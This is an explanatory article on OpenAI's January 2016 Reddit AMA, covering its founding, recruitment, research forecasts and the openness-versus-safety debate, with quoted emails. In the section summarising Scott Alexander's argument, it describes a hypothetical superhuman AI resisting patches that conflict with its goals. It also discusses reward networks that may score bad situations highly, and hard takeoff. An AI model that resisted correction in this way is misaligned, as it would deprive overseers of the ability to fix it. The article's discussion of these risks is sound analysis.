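# The OpenAI research team's January 2016 AMA on r/MachineLearning

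## The question session of 9 January 2016 and who took part

On Saturday 9 January 2016, seven founding members of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory announced four weeks earlier, answered questions on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for people who build or study learning systems. The session was an AMA ("ask me anything"), in which guests open a thread, users post written questions, and the guests choose which to answer. Users asked how the laboratory had come about, what it would work on, where its code would appear, and what would happen if openness and safety conflicted.

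Futurism, a science and technology news site, published a selection of the exchanges and named the seven participants. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. He described himself to the forum as a relative newcomer to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, was known for his scientific work. He had taken up neural networks as an undergraduate in Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton worked. Popular Science still called him a research scientist at Google in its launch-day article, *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*.

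The other five were researchers and engineers. Andrej Karpathy worked on image recognition and had written a blog post on char-rnn, a program that learns to produce text one character at a time. Brockman told the forum that posts like it had drawn him into the field. Durk Kingma worked on generative models, which learn to produce text, images, sound or other data resembling their training examples. John Schulman worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the system's behaviour in training and so determines what it learns to pursue. Wojciech Zaremba was a deep learning researcher whom Facebook's AI laboratory had tried to hire. Vicki Cheung was an engineer who had worked at Duolingo, a language-learning company.

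Futurism's list does not include two of OpenAI's nine founding members, Trevor Blackwell and Pamela Vagata, or its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Questions about ethics and oversight therefore went to the technical staff rather than the co-chairs.

### What OpenAI had announced

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December in a post signed by Brockman and Sutskever. They described a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. Nine donors had together committed $1 billion: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman ran. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

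Brockman and Sutskever wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. They did not require researchers to publish, and they did not mention datasets or trained models. Higginbotham (2015) described the commitment more firmly the same day in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reporting that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

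An earlier draft of the launch post survives from November, when the founders still planned to call the group YC AI. YC Research's *Introducing YC AI* gives the long-term goal as "beneficial AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. The launch post uses "human-level AI" instead and does not contain the abbreviation. In the draft's nearer-term plans, the group would seek breakthroughs in reinforcement learning and in unsupervised learning, which is learning from data that people have not labelled with correct answers. It would also share its work freely "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety".

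The launch post's paragraph on publishing did not include that explicit exception, but a trace of it remained elsewhere in the post. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends at "as possible". It is unclear who made the change or when, but people who read the post in its first days saw a safety qualification that has since been removed.

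The funding figure also rose from more than $100 million in the November draft to $1 billion at launch. Musk wrote to Brockman on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The donations for which court reporting gives a sum were much smaller. Musk gave $38 million before he left the board in 2018, according to OpenAI, as reported in Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Brockman, one of the nine donors, had pledged $100,000 and conceded in court that he never paid it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

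### Brockman's account of the founding

One user asked whether OpenAI had been the team's own idea, an investor's proposal, or a "meeting of the minds". Brockman chose the last. He wrote that OpenAI began as a series of one-on-one conversations about the future of AI among people from the technology industry and the research community. Over a dinner in Palo Alto in the summer of 2015, they formed a plan for an organisation, and afterwards he worked full time on assembling the group.

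Accounts of the dinner differ, though the town and month matter little. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* places it in neighbouring Menlo Park in about July and names Altman as the organiser. Its guest list includes Brockman, Sutskever and Musk, along with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, three researchers who were not among the founding members at launch. Brockman dates the dinner to August in a later post on his blog.

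Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that AI was almost certainly coming, that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and that Y Combinator might start a "Manhattan Project for AI". By 24 June he had sketched a starting group of seven to ten people and a five-person governing board, and Musk had replied that he agreed on everything. Brockman recalls in the blog post that Musk and Altman brought a "crisp vision". His Reddit answer describes fairly how the team gathered, but its account of where the idea came from leaves out Musk and Altman, who were two of the idea's main originators and also donors to OpenAI. The user had explicitly asked about investors.

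Musk has since given yet another account of how OpenAI began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that it essentially came out of a discussion with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. Musk was testifying as a plaintiff suing OpenAI, which makes his account somewhat less reliable, but he had voiced his worry publicly well before the lawsuit. In October 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in February 2015 Altman wrote something very similar about superhuman AI on his blog.

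Two ideas lay behind fears of this sort. The control problem is the problem of making a very capable AI system do what its makers intend, and Sutskever brought it up in one of his answers. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise of such a system from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which would leave its makers little time to notice and correct a mistake. The founders had written about it in their private correspondence the previous week.

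### Why a new laboratory would go to Reddit

OpenAI needed AI researchers, and most of them worked for its competitors. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. Google also owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that the founders treated as their main rival in their emails. Fortune (2023) described the bitter contest to hire Sutskever as a big part of why Musk and Page are no longer friends.

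The emails of November and December 2015 show how much recruitment shaped the founders' public statements. Brockman sent Musk the draft announcement on 22 November and wrote that its message had above all to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He also wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. Musk wanted a text for the general public, with a longer, more technical version for recruits. On 8 December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent" and doubted that Brockman quite understood this, although Brockman had written much the same to him two weeks before.

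Three days later, on the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. Altman had heard that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's annual conference, which was meeting in Montreal from 7 to 12 December. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Within the hour Altman reported that Sutskever had committed, and the announcement naming him as research director went out that afternoon. The November draft had listed a tenth founding member, Keith Adams, whose name does not appear in the launch post.

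That same afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that rival organisations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin" and that their most important task was to recruit the best people. He advised them to consider brilliant candidates who had not finished a graduate or even an undergraduate degree, and to hire them before their first breakthrough.

OpenAI could not win these people on pay. Brockman set out the figures in an email the following February. OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to every salary and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers. DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 in total, which he thought he could push to $300,000. Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. In his draft of the announcement, Altman admitted that the pay was low compared with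 what others would offer, but in the published sentence OpenAI admitted only that the work is difficult. The founders could instead offer the mission, the company of the other recruits and a place to do science. Brockman told Business Insider, for *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, that one inspiration was Xerox PARC, the corporate laboratory where researchers developed the graphical user interface and ethernet networking.

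r/MachineLearning was a good place to make that offer. It was still small. The Hive Index, in *About r/MachineLearning*, gives its growth as 19,000 members in 2015 and 34,000 in 2016, against 338,000 in 2018. If these are yearly additions, as they appear to be, the forum had somewhere around 40,000 members when OpenAI's team sat down to answer. TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016* describes a readership running from veteran scientists to beginners, which is close to the range of people Musk had told the team to consider.

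AMAs were also an established custom there, and leading figures in the field had already held them on Reddit. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) covers Hinton's session, and FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* covers that of LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) recounts the April 2015 session with Ng and Coates, who worked at the Chinese search company Baidu. Some questions in these sessions were blunt, and OpenAI's team could expect the same. According to FastML, one user asked Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks with memory, why Hinton, LeCun and the researcher Yoshua Bengio were always talking to one another at conferences and never to Schmidhuber.

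Many of the readers wanted jobs, too. Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, held its own AMA on the forum in August 2016. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) counted around 40 questions, about 5% of the total, on the education needed for a career in machine learning. The post opens with the blogger's wish for a job like those of the Google Brain team. In OpenAI's session, a user asked how the team had got into deep learning. Brockman replied that he had taught himself from tutorials, blog posts, books and online competitions. He said he had found the field surprisingly accessible and encouraged others who had been watching it to try it.

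The session was probably a recruiting exercise, judging by the emails, the timing and the audience, though nobody calls it that in the published answers. Futurism's introduction also ends with a mention that OpenAI is hiring.

### The record of the session

Every AMA answer quoted here comes from Futurism's selection. Futurism's editors chose what they considered some of the best questions and warned that they might have edited questions and answers for length and clarity. They printed twelve questions and fourteen replies. Sutskever wrote five of the replies, Brockman four, Zaremba two, and Karpathy and Kingma one each. The other reply, a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do, is unattributed. Schulman and Cheung took part, but no reply is attributed to either. Only one questioner is identified by username, \_AndrewB\_, who asked about ethics oversight and research directions. Several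 answers are missing their web links, and only an open bracket remains where Brockman linked to the code.

An edited selection is decent evidence that a person took a position, but it doesn't show how often users raised a subject or what the team left unanswered, so it is poor evidence of emphasis. An editor may also have changed the wording, which weakens any argument that depends on one exact word in an answer.

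The private emails are useful because they carry dates and times and were not written for the public. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, and many of the emails became public as exhibits. OpenAI (2024) published others itself, under the heading *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury had sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Both sides released the messages that helped their case, so the lack of an email on a subject does not show that none was written.

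## What the team said about research, and how its forecasts fared

When \_AndrewB\_ asked what OpenAI would work on, Sutskever said that in the near term it would pursue new approaches to reinforcement learning, methods of training generative models, and ways of "inferring algorithms from data". The user had also wondered whether the team would take up something practical, such as medical diagnosis. In Futurism's selection of the answers, Sutskever replied that it would keep mainly to basic research, since a healthy community was already applying machine learning to such problems.

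Another user pointed out that deep learning was only the field's latest favourite, after graphical models and other methods, and asked who would lead work on anything else. Sutskever's reply implied that nobody would. He wrote that deep learning was the most promising area at the time and that such a small team needed people with similar backgrounds, but that the team would spend time on a new technique that looked likely to produce good results.

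Someone else asked what the hardest open problem in AI was. Sutskever answered that it was to "build AI", but he set that aside because nobody can work on it directly. Among more workable problems, he expected progress in unsupervised learning within a few years because of recent advances in training generative models. He also recommended work on supervised learning and on exploration, which is how a reinforcement learning system finds actions worth repeating.

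His expectation about unsupervised learning was the best forecast of the session. In 2018 OpenAI released its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer), a generative model that learns from unlabelled text. It uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But apart from Brockman's praise for the char-rnn post, nobody in the published answers mentions models that write text.

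### The technical goals of June 2016

Five months after the session, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. They wanted a metric of how well an agent achieves its user's goal across many environments, an off-the-shelf robot that could do basic housework, an agent that understood natural language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games.

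The language goal now looks like a description of a chatbot. The four founders wanted a system that could carry on a conversation, fully understand a document and follow complex instructions, and they wrote that no promising algorithms for this existed. They mentioned generative models only under the games goal, as something that fast learning would require. Generative models of text came first, and capable agents were later built on them.

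In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" that early OpenAI had shared. His own project there, part of a platform called Universe, was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks it came far too early. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that earns a reward, and an agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that already has useful internal representations of the world.

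Exploration, which Sutskever listed as a research direction, was a real obstacle, but much of the remedy came from the other direction he listed, generative models. Karpathy was judging in hindsight, and he says he was already suspicious of games at the time. But the June 2016 goals support his description of what OpenAI was doing.

Reinforcement learning proved useful later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes from OpenAI's figures that its models hardly improved at predicting text in the almost three years between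 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that most of the progress must have come from later stages of training.

Figures from Anthropic, a rival laboratory, fit this too. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Test set-ups varied, so small gaps in these scores mean little.

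Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning is "terrible", though less bad than what came before. In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer three times. Training then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including the mistaken ones. By that account, the field still needs the "new approaches" Sutskever wanted.

Inferring algorithms from data is the hardest of Sutskever's directions to judge, because he did not elaborate on it. The phrase suggests a network that works out a procedure from examples, without a programmer writing it down. Language models do some of this as a by-product. A suitably trained network can take several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, then a new first number, and produce the matching second number without any change to its parameters. Karpathy recalled research that found traces of a standard fitting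 procedure inside such networks, but he added that nobody really knows what they do.

### Karpathy and the genie

One user asked the team to imagine a genie who would upgrade their Titan X, a graphics card that researchers used for training neural networks, to the level that current trends, naively extrapolated, would reach by 2050, 2100 or even 3000. The user asked whether the team could then build AGI in a few weeks, and what the nearest year was that would give them a better than even chance.

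Karpathy named no year. He wrote that, to a first approximation, three things limit progress in AI: compute (available computing power), data and algorithms. He considered data just as critical as compute, which most people thought of as the main bottleneck. With a graphics card from 2100, he could train his existing networks on ImageNet's labelled photographs or on Atari video games much faster and run more experiments. But he would still lack richer data, benchmarks and environments, and would not know what to do with the extra power.

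He then imagined also having thousands of robots with full perception and instant communication, which would supply a lot of interesting data. He thought the team would have several ideas but would not know what software to run on the robots or what objective to have them optimise. He concluded that AGI was "quite far" off, and added that the field also lacked people, tools and infrastructure.

Karpathy later ran a small version of this experiment himself. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original training took three days on a workstation. His laptop took about 90 seconds, and the resulting network misclassified about 4% of the test images, against 5% in 1989. Using a computer thousands of times faster had mostly just saved time. Modern algorithms then cut the errors by more than half, and he told Patel that reducing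 them further took both more data and more computation. He called the contributions "surprisingly equal". This result almost exactly matches what he had told the forum, though it comes from one tiny network.

### What training on text supplied

Language-model training supplied both an objective and the data for it. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text itself contains the correct answer, so nobody needs to label it, and any writing can be used for training. If the network gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which is the average penalty over all the text.

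Karpathy's 2016 answer has held up worst on the subject of data. He wrote that the data that mattered came in "a very specific processed form" and was "not just out there on the internet somewhere", but a great deal of it was on the internet. By 2025 he was describing modern models as built by imitating internet documents. The earlier answer was partly right, because the later stages of training need problems whose answers a program or a person can score.

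His robots remain the harder case. A network learns a lot by predicting text, but that does not determine what a robot should try to do in a kitchen. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021 without having built the household robot.

Zaremba took a more relaxed view of data than Karpathy did in the same session. A user had asked whether OpenAI would compile open datasets, given the advantage that Google and Facebook had in data. Zaremba replied that the team would build a dataset if it found one that would advance research, but that researchers could often do very good work with what already existed. Data mattered more urgently, he thought, to a company that needed a strong result than to a researcher looking for a better model. (He dealt separately with proprietary data, which he hoped to use little.)

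He also argued that ImageNet was valuable for its benchmark, competition and workshops as well as its photographs. The history of the field supports this. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, which Sutskever helped to build, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and Karpathy recalls that it turned everyone towards neural networks. Because the methods shared a test, outsiders could see at once that one had beaten the rest. Zaremba's distinction between companies and researchers has been a less reliable guide to OpenAI, which later became a company that needed strong results.

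### Compute against algorithms

Researchers now try to measure how much each of Karpathy's limits matters. One difficulty is that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* grows, passing 50% where the two are equal. The scale resembles the metric OpenAI promised in June 2016, though people outside OpenAI built it from tests that others had made.

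Combining this scale with estimates of training compute gives a rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 by tracking the cheapest models to match a given level. The older estimate covers only the text-prediction stage of training, which explains some of the gap, but the wide range is still a reason not to rely on any single number.

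Algorithms and compute are also hard to treat as separate quantities, because the benefit of a better algorithm can grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, a type of network used for text before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, it would have needed about 77 times as much at 2017's usual scale. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the large-scale figures rest on long extrapolations.

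If they are right, an LSTM wastes more of a card's power than a transformer does, and the gap grows with the size of the card. The transformer did not exist yet in January 2016, so the genie's card would have been less useful then, which supports Karpathy. But someone with such a card could have tested ideas at a scale where the important differences show up, which makes faster experiments worth more than his answer suggests.

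*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates this with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the amount available for experiments. With the same researchers, ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times the compute about 22 times as fast. The formula isn't reliable as far ahead as 2100, but it is a reasonable picture of what Karpathy called iteration speed.

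Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that both algorithms and compute matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that view. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

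Sutskever has shifted his emphasis back to ideas. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research to follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. Anthropic's account of 2026 fits his view fairly well.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Plain text prediction, the method that answered Karpathy's question about objectives, evidently still yields gains. But a plot of loss against date doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, and OpenAI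 acknowledges that the test set is small.

### Speech, translation and music

In an answer selected by Futurism, an unnamed team member said that speech recognition and machine translation "between any languages" should be fully solvable in the near future. The same person expected apps that count the calories in a photographed meal, track every product in a supermarket or detect burglars. Researchers at the University of Tübingen had just shown how to repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and the team member predicted that the same would be possible for music, such as turning Chopin into dubstep in the style of the producer Skrillex. Kingma also expected fluent text-to-speech.

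Kingma's forecast was the first to come true. In September 2016 DeepMind presented WaveNet, a generative model that produced unusually natural speech. OpenAI released Jukebox, which generates songs in the style of chosen artists, in 2020, and Whisper, which transcribes speech in dozens of languages, in 2022. The forecasts were easy to meet because they included no dates or tests. Translation between *any* languages was the harder one, because most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little recorded speech or writing for a model to learn from.

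## What the team said about openness and safety, and the objections of the time

One user whose question appeared in Futurism's selection worried that AI could become very dangerous in one to three decades, through bad actors or accidents, and that too much openness might be a mistake. The user asked how well OpenAI's culture would help it recognise and respond to signs of danger, and what the team would do if openness and safety conflicted.

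Brockman replied that OpenAI considered only its mission of benefiting humanity immutable, and everything else a tactic. He said the best tactic for the moment was to be "quite open", meaning publishing research, releasing code, and working with universities and companies to deploy AI systems. He found it very hard to predict what would do the most good later. OpenAI would keep changing its tactics and would be open about any change, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe". In an irreconcilable conflict, it would put safety first. He did not address the question about recognising danger in his published answer.

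Sutskever took the same position when answering a question about ethics. He said the "Open" in the name meant that OpenAI wanted everyone to benefit from AI as much as possible, and that publishing papers and releasing code was the best strategy "today". If OpenAI made a discovery that could easily be used to build something malicious, he said, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result.

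There is a good case for this position, because a laboratory that promised to publish all its results and code would have to publish the dangerous ones too. Anyone worried about AI should prefer a laboratory that can withhold them, and announcing the exception in advance is more honest than promising everything and then breaking the promise. Brockman's promise to be open about changes of approach also gave outsiders a commitment they could hold OpenAI to. But OpenAI would decide for itself when the exception applied. If it judged that even announcing a change was unsafe, outsiders would not learn about the discovery or the change.

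### Company work, data and oversight

Brockman could imagine OpenAI producing proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it, but only as a very rare exception and for exceptional benefit outside that company.

Another user expected companies to give OpenAI data that the public could not see, and asked how the research could stay open. Zaremba replied that the team intended to use public datasets for most of its work. If it came to rely heavily on a company's data, it would try to persuade the company to release a suitably anonymised version, or else use less of it. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, had raised the same concern three days after the launch in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), where he called open algorithms only a first step. Zaremba's answer partly addresses this concern, but the company supplying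 the data would still decide whether anyone else got it.

\_AndrewB\_ asked whether OpenAI would have a dedicated ethics team or rely on its researchers' judgement, and on Sutskever's in particular. Sutskever said OpenAI would build an ethics committee, starting with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman and expanding it seriously over time. He thought the mission mattered more than the committee. He expected the wider machine learning community to make many if not most of the breakthroughs, and hoped it would discuss future problems even if they seemed decades away.

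This was thin oversight, because the committee's two members were OpenAI's co-chairs and donors. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly in California, had already asked who would define the "good outcome" OpenAI was promising, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) republished on 15 December. He noted that some of the backers held libertarian views that the public might not share. Sutskever's answer meant that, for the time being, two of the backers would define the good outcome.

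Sutskever acknowledged the control problem, saying that it may be difficult to predict what a capable robot will want if its reward function is itself a large neural network. When a programmer writes the reward function by hand, giving one point for each plate in the rack, for example, anyone can read what the robot is learning to pursue. A large network has no such readable rule, so people can only show it situations and look at the scores it gives. In training, the robot may come across situations that nobody tried and that the network scores highly for bad reasons. Sutskever said that nobody could build such a robot yet. Within eighteen months, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had produced a simple version by training simulated robots with a neural network that had learned its scores from people's judgements.

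### Alexander's case against sharing

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published the objection that reached OpenAI's founders. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex, he complained that people kept asking what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used a superhuman AI, when he would be delighted if anybody at all could control the first one. He proposed considering instead a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

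Alexander starts from the premise that an unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than a safe one, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the smartest researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good puts his results on the internet before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it runs.

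How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves, and Alexander thought a hard takeoff was a serious possibility. He pointed out that evolution took millions of years to get from cows to the first hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of evolutionary work, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so nearly all the practical differences fall in a tiny range at the top. AI researchers might therefore need to discover only enough principles to reach the level of a cow, and could then get to human level and beyond by simulating more neurons.

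His last premise is that AI is hard to control. Google Maps occasionally directs a driver over a cliff, and Google patches it. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch because the change would conflict with its existing goals. Good behaviour in a cow-level system also wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in a superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr. Good would need time to test carefully at the lower level, and he would lose that time by publishing his code.

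Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI, but he didn't think this benefit was worth the risk. He argued that a government would notice a company slowly becoming as powerful as itself, and would break it up or regulate it. An AI could overpower a government only by improving too fast for the government to react, and in that case nobody should be giving the research to people who would misuse it either.

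The argument is valid, I think most readers would agree, but the premise about speed carries a lot of the weight.

Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January, had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February, and started building a ring around the sun. AI has instead improved visibly over the years since, which is evidence against the fastest version of his scenario but doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. Alexander also assumed that slow progress would make control manageable, because people could adjust many roughly equal systems until the systems cooperated. He said little about the case where progress is slow but control stays hard. In that case, published code would help outsiders find faults but also let careless people run the faulty system.

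Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had petitioned for transparency, addressed the question of speed that March in a reply titled *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) expected the first human-level AI to require large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral would need far more than a download, and Alexander had given him a supercomputer without saying where it came from.

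### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Musk and Altman had already answered the Dr. Evil question in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk said they had debated it "quite a bit" and thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman argued that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

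This reply works only if the systems are roughly equal in power, if most of them do what well-meaning people want, and if defending is not much harder than attacking. A hard takeoff would end the rough equality, and if the control problem were unsolved, well-meaning people would not control their own systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander was drawing on, examined the reply more closely in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), a paper on the long-term effects of sharing source code, science and other information. In the journal version, Bostrom doubts that a large number of AIs would protect anyone, since having many competing modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. If laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may also share the same flaw and fail together, so openness could weaken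 the check that Altman was counting on. Some technologies may also favour attack. If anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and defence is very expensive, more independent actors increase the chance that one of them releases it.

Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the race to develop AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them will be near the front. If a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with rivals just behind may lose the lead to somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

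He also saw benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outside researchers work on a system's safety, which they may be less prone to wishful thinking about. He thought most openness was desirable in the near term. Information released early would probably have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous, so a project might start open and become closed later.

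That is more or less the policy Brockman and Sutskever described on Reddit. Bostrom's objection was that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it chooses has not credibly committed to sharing the fruits of advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons for openness. Sutskever's definition of "open" partly avoids this problem, since it promises to share the benefits of AI and not the science. But then something other than publication has to guarantee the benefits, and in the published answers the team offered only its mission and a two-man committee.

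Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested deciding separately whether to share each kind of information. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. She considered releasing all the code for an AGI extremely unsafe, but suggested that a developer could publish the part that defines the system's objective and withhold the part that pursues it, so that the public could check what the system was for. Her proposal is more specific than anything in the AMA answers, where Brockman and Sutskever did not say which kinds of information OpenAI would withhold first.

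### The emails of 2 January 2016

The founders had discussed Alexander's essay a week before the AMA. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces a court document in which Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind, wrote to Musk about OpenAI's interviews. He told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. As the head of a rival, Hassabis had his own reasons to dislike OpenAI's pitch, but that doesn't affect whether the argument was right.

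Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever began his reply by accurately summarizing Alexander's argument that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute the argument, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, less than an hour after Hassabis's email.

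The table sets Sutskever's email beside what he and Brockman told the forum seven days later.

| Subject | Sutskever's email, 2 January | AMA answers, 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "open" | Everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after someone has built it | Everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible |
| Sharing research now | Right in the short and possibly medium term | The best strategy "today" |
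| Sharing less later | Will make sense as OpenAI gets closer to building AI | Possible, if a discovery proves dangerous or safety and openness conflict |
| Withholding the science | "Totally OK" | No direct statement; OpenAI would take care over distribution |
| Reason for sharing now | Recruitment | The greatest benefit to humanity |
| Hard takeoff | The scenario under discussion | No mention |

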